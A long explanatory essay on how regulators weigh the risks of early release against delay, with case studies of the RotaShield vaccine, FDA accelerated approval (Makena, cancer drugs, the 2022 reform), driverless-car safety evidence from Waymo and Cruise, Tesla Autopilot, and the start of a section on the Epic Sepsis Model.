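His comparison holds even under much more pessimistic assumptions. About 130 million children were born each year, so at the highest estimate of the risk, vaccinating all of them would have caused about 28,000 cases of intussusception a year. If RotaShield had prevented half of rotavirus deaths, roughly in line with its successors' results in poor countries, it would have saved 300,000 children a year. Even if every case of intussusception had been fatal, the vaccine would have prevented about ten times as many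 deaths as it caused.

The estimate of "millions" of lives is harder to defend. Saving 300,000 lives a year would have saved 2.1 million over the seven years before the next vaccines, but only if every child had received the vaccine. If a third had, it would have saved 700,000. RotaShield cost $38 a dose in the United States, and few of the countries with the most deaths could have paid anything close to that. Price and delivery explain part of the wait, so it would be wrong to attribute all of those deaths to safety testing.

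### Trust and double standards

The Los Angeles Times reported in 2004 that officials in Africa and Asia feared the political consequences of becoming a dumping ground for a vaccine that a rich country had discarded. Parents who heard that Americans had rejected it might refuse other vaccines too. American officials also worried about public confidence in vaccination at home. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), based on meeting transcripts and interviews with participants, concludes that this concern significantly shaped the withdrawal. American officials also foresaw the withdrawal's consequences abroad.

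Weijer answered the charge of a double standard by calling it "imperialistic" to impose an American standard of safety on a country where one child in 200 died of rotavirus. This is a persuasive argument for letting each country weigh the risk for itself, but in 1999 no government in Africa or Asia had the evidence to do so. Umesh Parashar of the CDC pointed out that RotaShield had not been through trials in those regions, so policymakers could not be sure what benefit they would get in return for the risk. Wyeth had also stopped making the vaccine.

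Trials in rich and poor countries at the same time might have prevented the impasse. But Merck ran its large trial only where it was confident that hospitals could detect and treat intussusception quickly. This protected the infants in the trial, but it produced no evidence from the places with the most to gain from the vaccine.

A small company, Biovirx, later acquired the licence for RotaShield and promoted studies suggesting that the risk disappeared if infants had their first dose early. WHO's safety committee considered a similar claim in 2005 and found that too few very young infants had received the vaccine to show whether early vaccination was safer. It also said many countries would struggle to keep to a strict schedule.

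### Peltzman and the cost of strict approval

The rotavirus case is part of a wider argument that strict approval rules cause deaths by keeping useful products from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman began the modern debate in 1973 with *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He studied a 1962 American law that required manufacturers to prove a new drug effective as well as safe. Congress passed it after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The number of new drugs reaching the market each year then fell by more than half. Peltzman used data from earlier years to estimate how many would have appeared without the law. He concluded that keeping out ineffective drugs had little benefit, and that consumers lost as much overall as they would from a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

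Later critics of the FDA expressed the loss in lives and argued that officials have an incentive to be cautious. An official who approves a harmful product can expect to hear from its victims, while patients who die waiting for a useful one seldom know that it was delayed. The CDC's July 1999 report lists the age, sex and home state of each of the 15 infants with intussusception, but nobody could identify the children RotaShield would have saved.

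Critics of Peltzman's evidence object that the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962, so the law cannot explain all of the decline. Companies may also have been running out of easy discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. They found that research was yielding fewer new drugs in both countries, but that the decline was steeper in the United States. This suggests that regulation caused part of the decline, though less than a simple before-and-after comparison implies.

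Another objection is that a count of new drugs gives a minor variation on an existing pill the same weight as the first treatment for a fatal disease, even though losing the variation does patients little harm. Peltzman tried to address this by inferring the value of drugs from what people bought. But Congress had acted because doctors and patients often could not tell whether a drug worked. People may keep buying a useless remedy for an illness that clears up by itself, which makes the remedy look valuable. His method could therefore understate the benefit of requiring proof that drugs worked.

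## Medicines approved on condition of later trials

Children in poor countries waited years for a rotavirus vaccine, partly because companies had to run enormous trials to look for one rare side effect. A regulator can try to avoid such delays by letting patients have a promising medicine now, on condition that the company finishes testing it later. The FDA has done this since 1992 through a scheme called accelerated approval.

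A new drug usually goes through three rounds of human trials. In the first, the company gives it to a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose, and in the second, to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it helps their illness. In the last and largest round, researchers usually choose at random which patients receive the drug and which receive a placebo or the usual treatment. Since the 1962 law that Peltzman criticised, American companies have had to prove that their drugs work. During the AIDS epidemic, people were dying while they waited for that proof. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes accelerated approval as a response to that crisis.

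### Surrogate measures

Under accelerated approval, a company can rely on a surrogate measure, such as a blood test or a scan, if the FDA thinks it "reasonably likely" to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that they do.

Surrogates save time because a survival trial has to wait for people to die. A standard formula gives the number of deaths it needs:

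D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)²

Here D is the total number of deaths in two groups of equal size, and h is the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate without it. The constants are the same as in the vaccine calculation. The trial needs about 65 deaths to detect a drug that halves the death rate, and about 630 to detect one that cuts it by a fifth.

Tumours seldom shrink on their own, so a company can often see within months whether its drug shrinks them, even without a comparison group. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 accelerated cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to regular ones. The original trials had a median of 143 patients, and 69% of the trials had no comparison group.

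A surrogate can mislead even if it rises and falls with the illness. The FDA accepts lower LDL cholesterol as grounds for regular approval because a body of evidence shows that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes. The surrogates used for accelerated approval lack such evidence. They also don't measure harm. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, later trials found no gain in survival, partly because more patients died from the treatment itself.

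Regulators also have to decide how large a change in the surrogate is enough. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack a muscle protein called dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise it to at least 10% of the normal level to make a benefit likely. In 2016 the agency approved Sarepta's Exondys 51 based on levels below 1%. Sarepta missed its deadline for confirmatory data but still sells the drug.

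### Makena's twelve years on the market

In February 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a weekly hormone injection, for women who had already had a premature baby and were pregnant again with a single child. The main evidence was a trial published in 2003. *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women* reports that 36.3% of women on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, against 54.9% of those on placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear. Trials stopped early for this reason tend to overstate the effect, because chance results in the treatment's favor make stopping more likely.

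The first trial was not designed to show whether Makena reduced deaths or serious illness among newborns, which is the reason for preventing premature birth. The FDA therefore accepted early birth as a stand-in for these outcomes and required a second trial. That trial randomly assigned 1,708 women to Makena or placebo, almost four times as many as the first (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*). In 2019 the results showed no significant effect on births before 35 weeks or on deaths and serious illness among newborns.

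Makena stayed on sale until April 2023. The delay had several parts:

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to 2019 | about 8 years | The company completed the confirmatory trial |
| 2019 to October 2020 | about a year | The FDA's drug centre considered the result and proposed withdrawal |
| October 2020 to August 2021 | 10 months | The company asked for a hearing, and the FDA agreed to hold one |
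| August 2021 to October 2022 | 14 months | The two sides prepared, and disputed which documents each had to hand over |
| October 2022 to April 2023 | 6 months | The FDA held the hearing and made its decision |

The trial itself took the longest, and approval probably made it longer because a woman who fears losing a baby can get an approved drug from her own doctor instead of joining a trial and perhaps receiving a placebo. The patient representative at the hearing said that if Makena was on the market, "I would find a way to get it". Doctors also have to explain why a patient should let chance decide whether she receives an approved drug.

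A drop in willingness to take part can add decades to a trial. Suppose a trial needs 1,700 women, and 600 eligible women visit its clinics each year. Recruitment takes under six years if half of them agree to join, but 28 years if only one in ten does.

Most of the women in Makena's confirmatory trial lived outside the United States, and Covis, the drug's owner, used this to dispute the result. Covis argued that these women were at lower risk than those in the first trial, and that clinics in Ukraine and Russia might have misjudged how early the women's previous babies had been born. It also picked out a group of 87 higher-risk women who seemed to benefit. The FDA's staff replied that the drug had not worked better for higher-risk women in the first trial, and that none of the groups chosen in advance had benefited in the second. The staff's argument was stronger, because anyone who searches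 through 1,708 people after a failed trial has a good chance of finding 87 who did well.

Ordinary use could not have shown whether Makena worked. In the first trial, 45% of the women on placebo reached 37 weeks, so a doctor who prescribed Makena would have seen many full-term births even if the drug had no effect. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, a period of use reveals whether a product does more good than harm, but selling Makena revealed little about its benefit and probably slowed the trial that could measure it.

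At the hearing, all fifteen voting advisers agreed that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, and fourteen voted against leaving Makena on sale during another trial. Several pointed out that nobody had proved it useless. Covis warned that withdrawal would take away the only option for Black women, who have more premature births, and that pharmacies might mix their own, less safe versions. One adviser, Dr Ellenberg, answered that "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work". *17-Alpha-Hydroxyprogesterone vs. Placebo for Preventing of Recurrent Preterm Birth*, which pools the randomised trials, also found no reduction in premature births.

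If Makena didn't work, patients would lose little by giving it up. The difficulty of reversing its approval was mostly legal and political. According to Covis, use had fallen by 45% since the trial's publication, which suggests that many doctors acted on the evidence years before the regulator did, but more than half of the use continued. Fortune (2023) reported that Makena's withdrawal was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug approved on early data off the market. Avastin lost its breast cancer approval in 2011 but stayed on sale for other cancers. FDA (2023) lists eight generic applications withdrawn along with Makena.

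### How many cancer approvals led to proven benefits

Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs. The best recent study of whether these drugs help patients live longer or better is by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024). According to the American Association for Cancer Research's article *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), they followed 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, each for at least five years. Each approval is for one use of one drug, so a drug can count more than once.

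Trials had shown a benefit for 20 of the 46 accelerated approvals (43%), which The ASCO Post's *Study finds fewer than half of accelerated approval drugs show benefit* defines as longer survival or better quality of life. Yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without evidence of such a benefit. Companies had withdrawn ten, and the other seven still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years.

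The FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. Liu and colleagues looked at 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval. The confirmatory evidence was longer survival in 19 of them, a longer time before the cancer grew or the patient died in 21, and tumour shrinkage in seven. One drug received regular approval even though its confirmatory trial was negative. Cliff pointed out that after conversion the FDA has much less leverage to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

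The 43% figure is the share of drugs with a proven benefit, so the share that help patients could be higher. Some trials are too small to detect a modest gain in survival. In slow-growing cancers, patients may go on to other treatments, which makes it harder to compare the drugs being tested. Only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials that Tibau and colleagues examined had reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

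### The case for early access

Some drugs have justified the scheme. Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit it with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Merck says accelerated approval brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated the effects of early access for patients in Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people. About 179,000 of them took cancer drugs under 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020, and together they gained about 76,000 years of life by 2022, an average of about five months each. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. More than half of the patients took drugs with no proven effect on survival, and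 17% took drugs for uses that companies later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

These figures support the scheme more than they might seem to, because if the FDA had made every company wait for survival data, patients would have waited for the three best drugs too. But the FDA could have been more selective. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with a low benefit score or a serious safety warning at the outset took longer to reach regular approval. Drugs that turned out to lengthen life took a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the rest. The formula for deaths helps explain this difference, since a more effective drug needs a smaller trial. A drug whose confirmatory trial takes a long time will probably help patients less.

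*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It found that in everyday practice, patients did better on most of the accelerated drugs studied than on existing treatments. But patients were not randomly assigned to drugs, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Three of the four researchers worked for Genentech, which makes Avastin.

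### The 2022 reform

Congress tightened the rules after a dispute over Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA's advisers had voted against regular approval, but in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared protein deposits from the brain. Three advisers resigned. In 2022, government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials past their original completion date.

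The law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. The agency can also set recruitment targets, and companies must report their progress about every 180 days. A company that doesn't pursue its trial diligently can lose its approval through a faster procedure. This procedure did not apply to Makena, because that case had already begun.

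The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance document, explains how the agency intends to use its power to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval. The FDA will generally want a realistic completion date, evidence that the company can meet it, and the first patients already enrolled. Where patients are especially likely to avoid or leave a trial once they can buy the drug, it may require that recruitment be complete. In a case like Makena's, complete recruitment matters more than an early start, because a trial that had enrolled only a few women before approval would still have had to find the rest afterwards.

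A company can also design its trials to avoid this problem. It can run one randomised trial, seek accelerated approval on an early surrogate result, and keep following the same patients to see how long they live. Or it can run the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, who can't yet get the drug for their condition. The second approach makes recruitment easier but may never show whether the drug helps the patients it was first approved for. Liu and colleagues studied cancer drug approvals that were converted from accelerated to regular, and in 38% of these conversions the regular approval was for an earlier stage of treatment. If a trial in earlier-stage patients fails, doctors may not know what the failure means for the patients already taking the drug.

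There is good evidence that starting confirmatory trials early goes with a quicker answer. Tibau and colleagues found that cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials were running at the time of approval took a median of 2.8 years to reach regular approval, compared with 5.6 years for the others. Part of that gap may exist because companies with money and a promising drug start earlier. The Alzheimer's drug Leqembi, which works on the same deposits as Aduhelm, received accelerated approval from the FDA in January 2023, when its confirmatory trial was largely complete, and regular approval just six months later.

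The main objection to an early start comes from small companies, which may need the money that approval brings to pay for the trial. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the company planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, which it would receive only if the drug was approved. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients. Exceptions like this are reasonable for very rare diseases, but they leave the FDA relying on a company's promise to run the trial, as it did before the reform.

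### Yearly renewal in Europe

The European Union's version, conditional marketing authorisation, lasts one year at a time. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), an industry report, identifies this annual renewal as a basic legal difference from the American scheme. In the United States, an accelerated approval stays in force until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it, so a company benefits from prolonging any dispute over withdrawal. In the European Union, the authorisation expires automatically unless the company obtains a new decision each year.

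Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease, lost its approval in Europe and the United States after a confirmatory trial failed to show fewer deaths or liver transplants. Europe revoked it in 2024, and the American withdrawal took effect in November 2025. One drug isn't enough evidence that annual renewal made Europe act sooner. Renewal also doesn't speed up trials, and it won't protect patients if regulators renew out of habit.

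### Results since the reform

Only the maker of Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, has fought a withdrawal under the new procedure. The FDA took seven months to withdraw Pepaxto's approval, compared with 30 months for Makena under the old rules. But under those same rules, it took only 11 months to withdraw Avastin's approval for breast cancer. Pepaxto was also an easier case, because more patients died on Pepaxto in its confirmatory trial than on the drug it was compared with.

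Withdrawals of cancer approvals have become much more common, with six between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. The reform can't explain the whole increase, because the FDA had begun reviewing several cancer approvals in April 2021, twenty months before the law. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024, and the time to regular approval fell from 4.3 years to 2.3.

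Those averages probably exaggerate the improvement. If the periods refer to the year of approval, the later group can include only drugs whose cases ended quickly. A drug approved in 2020 and withdrawn in 2030 would take ten years, but nobody can count it yet. IntuitionLabs reports that the share of cancer drugs with a confirmatory trial under way at approval rose from 63% to 85% between the same two periods. This is better evidence of improvement because the FDA can record it on the day of approval, so unfinished cases do not distort it. Most of the later period came before the law, which suggests that the law reinforced a change already in progress.

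Recent confirmatory trials have also uncovered harm. In the trial of Andexxa, approved in 2018 to reverse the effect of blood thinners, 14.6% of patients given the drug developed clots, against 6.9% of those on usual care. It left the American market in December 2025. In March 2026 the maker of Tazverik, a cancer drug approved in 2020, withdrew it after its confirmatory trial showed an increase in new blood cancers. In both cases, patients outside the trial had been taking the drug for years without the safeguards that trial participants had.

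The FDA still finds it hard to act when patients have few alternatives. Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, failed on the main measure of its confirmatory trial. The agency granted regular approval for boys who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded a halt to shipments, but when families protested, it allowed them to resume for boys who could walk. In January 2026 it removed the approval for those who could not. Unlike a pill, a gene therapy cannot be stopped once given, so withdrawing approval protects only patients who have not yet received it.

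Sarepta reported in November 2025 that a confirmatory trial of two other Duchenne drugs had also missed its main target. The company is asking the FDA for regular approval anyway.

The FDA still regularly grants accelerated approval. In September 2026 it did so for a new drug combination for multiple myeloma, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM* (2026). Clinical Leader (2026) reported in May that the FDA's main guidance on the scheme, issued as a draft in 2024, was still not final. In a separate draft, the FDA prefers direct measures of benefit to surrogate measures where feasible, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026).

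That preference could matter beyond accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of two decades of adult cancer drug approvals. Most were regular approvals that extended existing drugs to new uses based on surrogate measures. The 2022 requirement for a confirmatory trial does not cover them.

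## Driverless cars and evidence that needs road miles

Makena's confirmatory trial needed 1,708 women. A driverless car developer would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to get equally direct evidence about deaths, because Americans drive about 92 million miles for every road death.

### The mileage calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out the distance for the research institute RAND. They started from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three from the vaccine trials works here too, with miles in place of infants. To be 95% confident that driverless cars are no worse than people, a developer needs this many miles without a death:

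3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. A test that allowed for one death would need about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. The last column of the table gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of confirming a 20% improvement.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show the cars are no worse | Miles to show the cars are 20% better |
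|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% better than human drivers, they would need nearly 10,000 years. The death rate from human driving also changes in the meantime. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

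*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448, an international safety standard, uses the same formula to decide when a road test can stop. If the car does something dangerous before then, engineers may have to modify it and start a new test. They can't keep adding miles to the old one until the result looks good, because that would make a false pass more likely.

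### Simulation and test tracks

Developers can create dangerous situations in a simulator or on a track much faster than they occur on the road. An engineer can simulate a child running out from behind a parked car a thousand times in an afternoon, while a car on the road may drive for months before it happens once. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

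This is good evidence that the software avoids many fatal human mistakes, but weak evidence about mistakes only the software would make, because people caused every crash in the sample. A simulator contains the hazards its designers imagined or copied from past crashes, and only driving on real roads can show what they left out. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, track tests and pilot studies, but expected some uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale.

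### RAND's case for early release

If nobody can settle the question of safety beforehand, waiting can also lead to deaths that earlier release would have prevented. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver, and by 2035 the cars are about 90% safer. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures.

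The early cars become nearly perfect only five years before the late ones go on sale, so much of the gap comes from the twenty-year head start in replacing human drivers. The model also assumes the public stays calm. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would, and she favoured releasing the cars when they were between "better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND discloses that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and says this did not influence the report.

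A bigger difficulty is knowing that the cars are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, confirming this for deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, so officials would have to act on weaker evidence and might be wrong. If they let the cars take over 1% of American driving, or about 30 billion miles a year, and the cars were 10% more dangerous than people, they would cause about 33 extra deaths a year, on top of the 327 that human drivers would have caused over the same distance. One year of data would be barely enough to reveal the difference. If the cars had already taken over 80% of driving, the same mistake would cause about 2,600 extra deaths a year. RAND's argument is therefore much stronger for a release that grows in steps.

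### California's permits

California has released driverless cars this way. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies to carry passengers.

| Permit | What the company may do | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| DMV testing | Drive on public roads with a safety driver, who can take over | Collision reports |
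| DMV driverless testing | Remove the safety driver | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver |
| DMV deployment | Operate commercially | 50,000 test miles without one |
| CPUC pilot | Carry passengers for free | The matching DMV permit and quarterly data, plus a passenger safety plan if there is no driver |
| CPUC deployment | Charge fares | As for a pilot, with more data each quarter |

The DMV adopted the mileage requirements in April 2026, after Waymo and its rival Cruise had moved through the stages. According to the DMV announcement carried by Sierra Daily News, a manufacturer must also prepare a "structured safety case", an argument backed by evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

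Most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case, because 50,000 miles of driving provides very little. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only crash rates more than about thirty times the human rate. The requirement is enough to stop a car that plainly can't drive, but not to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. When a safety driver takes over, engineers also have to work out afterwards what the car would have done otherwise.

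The permits let the service grow gradually. CPUC (2022) describes pilots in which companies could not charge fares or let strangers share a ride. The first permits for paid rides still required a safety driver and banned driving in heavy fog or heavy rain, according to Mondaq's *CPUC issues its first autonomous vehicle drivered deployment permits*. Paid driverless rides followed in June 2022, and on 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for them in San Francisco.

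Waymo's cars drove 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024, according to figures cited in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Through 2024, its cars did not use freeways without a human driver. By November 2026, they were doing so in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads before it enters a new city.

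### Waymo's record on injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers.

The human figure comes from police records of ordinary drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human count because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. Waymo's cars being newer could explain part of the gap, but Waymo cites an insurance study in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims per mile than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021.

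Empty cars explain another part of the reduction in injuries. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in crashes serious enough to be counted had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and an airbag inflates whether or not anyone is in the seat.

The best outside check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Since 2021, federal rules have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but many of these are so minor that a human driver would never have called the police. The researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 68% lower than human drivers', and its rate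 of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The institute and Waymo agree closely on injuries, but their methods differ greatly. The institute's human rate is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's 3.77, and its rate for Waymo's cars is also lower, at 0.28. Combining Waymo's higher figure for its cars with the institute's lower figure for people gives a smaller but still large reduction of 55%. This is a harsh test because it mixes two definitions of an injury crash. The results also vary by city. For all reportable crashes, the institute found a 76% reduction in Phoenix, only 35% in San Francisco, and no improvement in Austin, where it had few miles of data.

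The outside check is also limited because it relies on mileage that Waymo supplied. No federal rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive, although California's new rules do. Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crash that each kind of driver has. It covers every company that reports crashes, but it can't measure how often crashes happen.

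### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But their calculation assumes no deaths and one unchanging system, while Waymo's total combines miles from many versions of its software.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles through 2024. Human drivers in the same places were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of having none.

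At the same rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in two by June 2026, there would still be about a 6% chance of human drivers being in two or fewer over that distance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. It does report 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than expected, a difference of 55 crashes. That makes a higher death rate than human drivers' unlikely, unless the cars are prone to a rare kind of crash that kills people without causing many serious injuries.

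Waymo's miles are still less than one ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. California therefore got strong evidence about injuries from a service that very few people could have depended on. But most of that evidence came from paid rides, long after the state had granted the permits based on much less evidence.

### Cruise loses its permits

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing later that month, saying the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it stopped all driverless operations. Its owner, General Motors, ended funding for the robotaxi service in December 2024.

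The public had little reason to depend on Cruise. It had been allowed to charge for rides throughout San Francisco for less than three months, and its passengers could take a Waymo, a taxi or a bus instead. The reversal mainly hurt General Motors and Cruise's staff.

Nobody outside the company could say whether Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation, 38 of them in 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate without mileage data. The DMV acted because of one crash and because it had lost confidence in the company's account. That was reasonable, since a regulator that relies on a company for its evidence has little usable evidence once it stops trusting the company.

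### Waymo loses the freeways

The California DMV's 2026 rules let it restrict companies more precisely, by limiting their fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which their cars may drive (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of Highway 101 closed for construction (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that the cars had kept entering construction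 zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no collision or injury, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The ban was the second halt to its California freeway rides in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The ban doesn't contradict Waymo's injury figures, because those cover only ordinary streets. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Incidents in which a car enters a construction zone without hitting anyone also don't appear in injury statistics. The DMV acted on a warning sign before anyone was hurt, which American nuclear regulators failed to do with the valve malfunctions that preceded Three Mile Island.

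Keeping Waymo on city streets had a safety benefit too. Based on Waymo's own figures, there would have been about three more injury crashes per million miles if its passengers had gone back to human drivers there. A total ban would have given up this benefit to remove a danger found on freeways.

Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Fortune reported that they had passed half a million by November 2026. Adoption has been rapid, but there is less sign of dependence. A passenger who wants to cross Los Angeles can take a slower route on city streets or hire a human driver. Giving up driverless cars would become harder if taxi drivers left the trade or households sold their cars because they could rely on Waymo.

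Waymo also issued two safety recalls in 2026. By 30 November one of them still had no fix, according to Carscoops. Recalls are fairly easy for a company that owns and operates its cars, because it can update them or keep them in the depot without waiting for thousands of owners to respond.

### Driver assistance sold to car owners

Carmakers have released driver-assistance software much faster. The software can steer, brake and accelerate, but the owner has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Because the owner is legally the driver, a company doesn't need California's driverless permits to sell these systems. Federal law doesn't require approval before sale either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) usually steps in after it sees evidence of a defect.

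In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles over its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. In April 2024, NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. A test with trained, attentive safety drivers could easily have missed this problem, because the danger came from ordinary owners who trusted the system too much.

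Companies must report certain crashes involving these systems, but without mileage data it is hard to tell whether the software is safer than an unassisted driver. Tesla was able to send its remedy, which included stronger warnings to pay attention, as a software update. After further crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update had worked. In October 2025 it began another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the company's more advanced software had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road.

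## A sepsis alarm adopted by hospitals before outside testing

Like Tesla's Autopilot, the Epic Sepsis Model reached its users without a regulator approving it first. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It is one of the most widely used warning systems in American hospitals, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on before independent researchers had properly tested its accuracy.

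Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and at least 350,000 die in hospital or leave for hospice care, according to *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022). Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," said Tom Valley, an intensive-care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

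### Adoption through the record system

The model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, using whatever staff have entered in the patient's record. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight. The company built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

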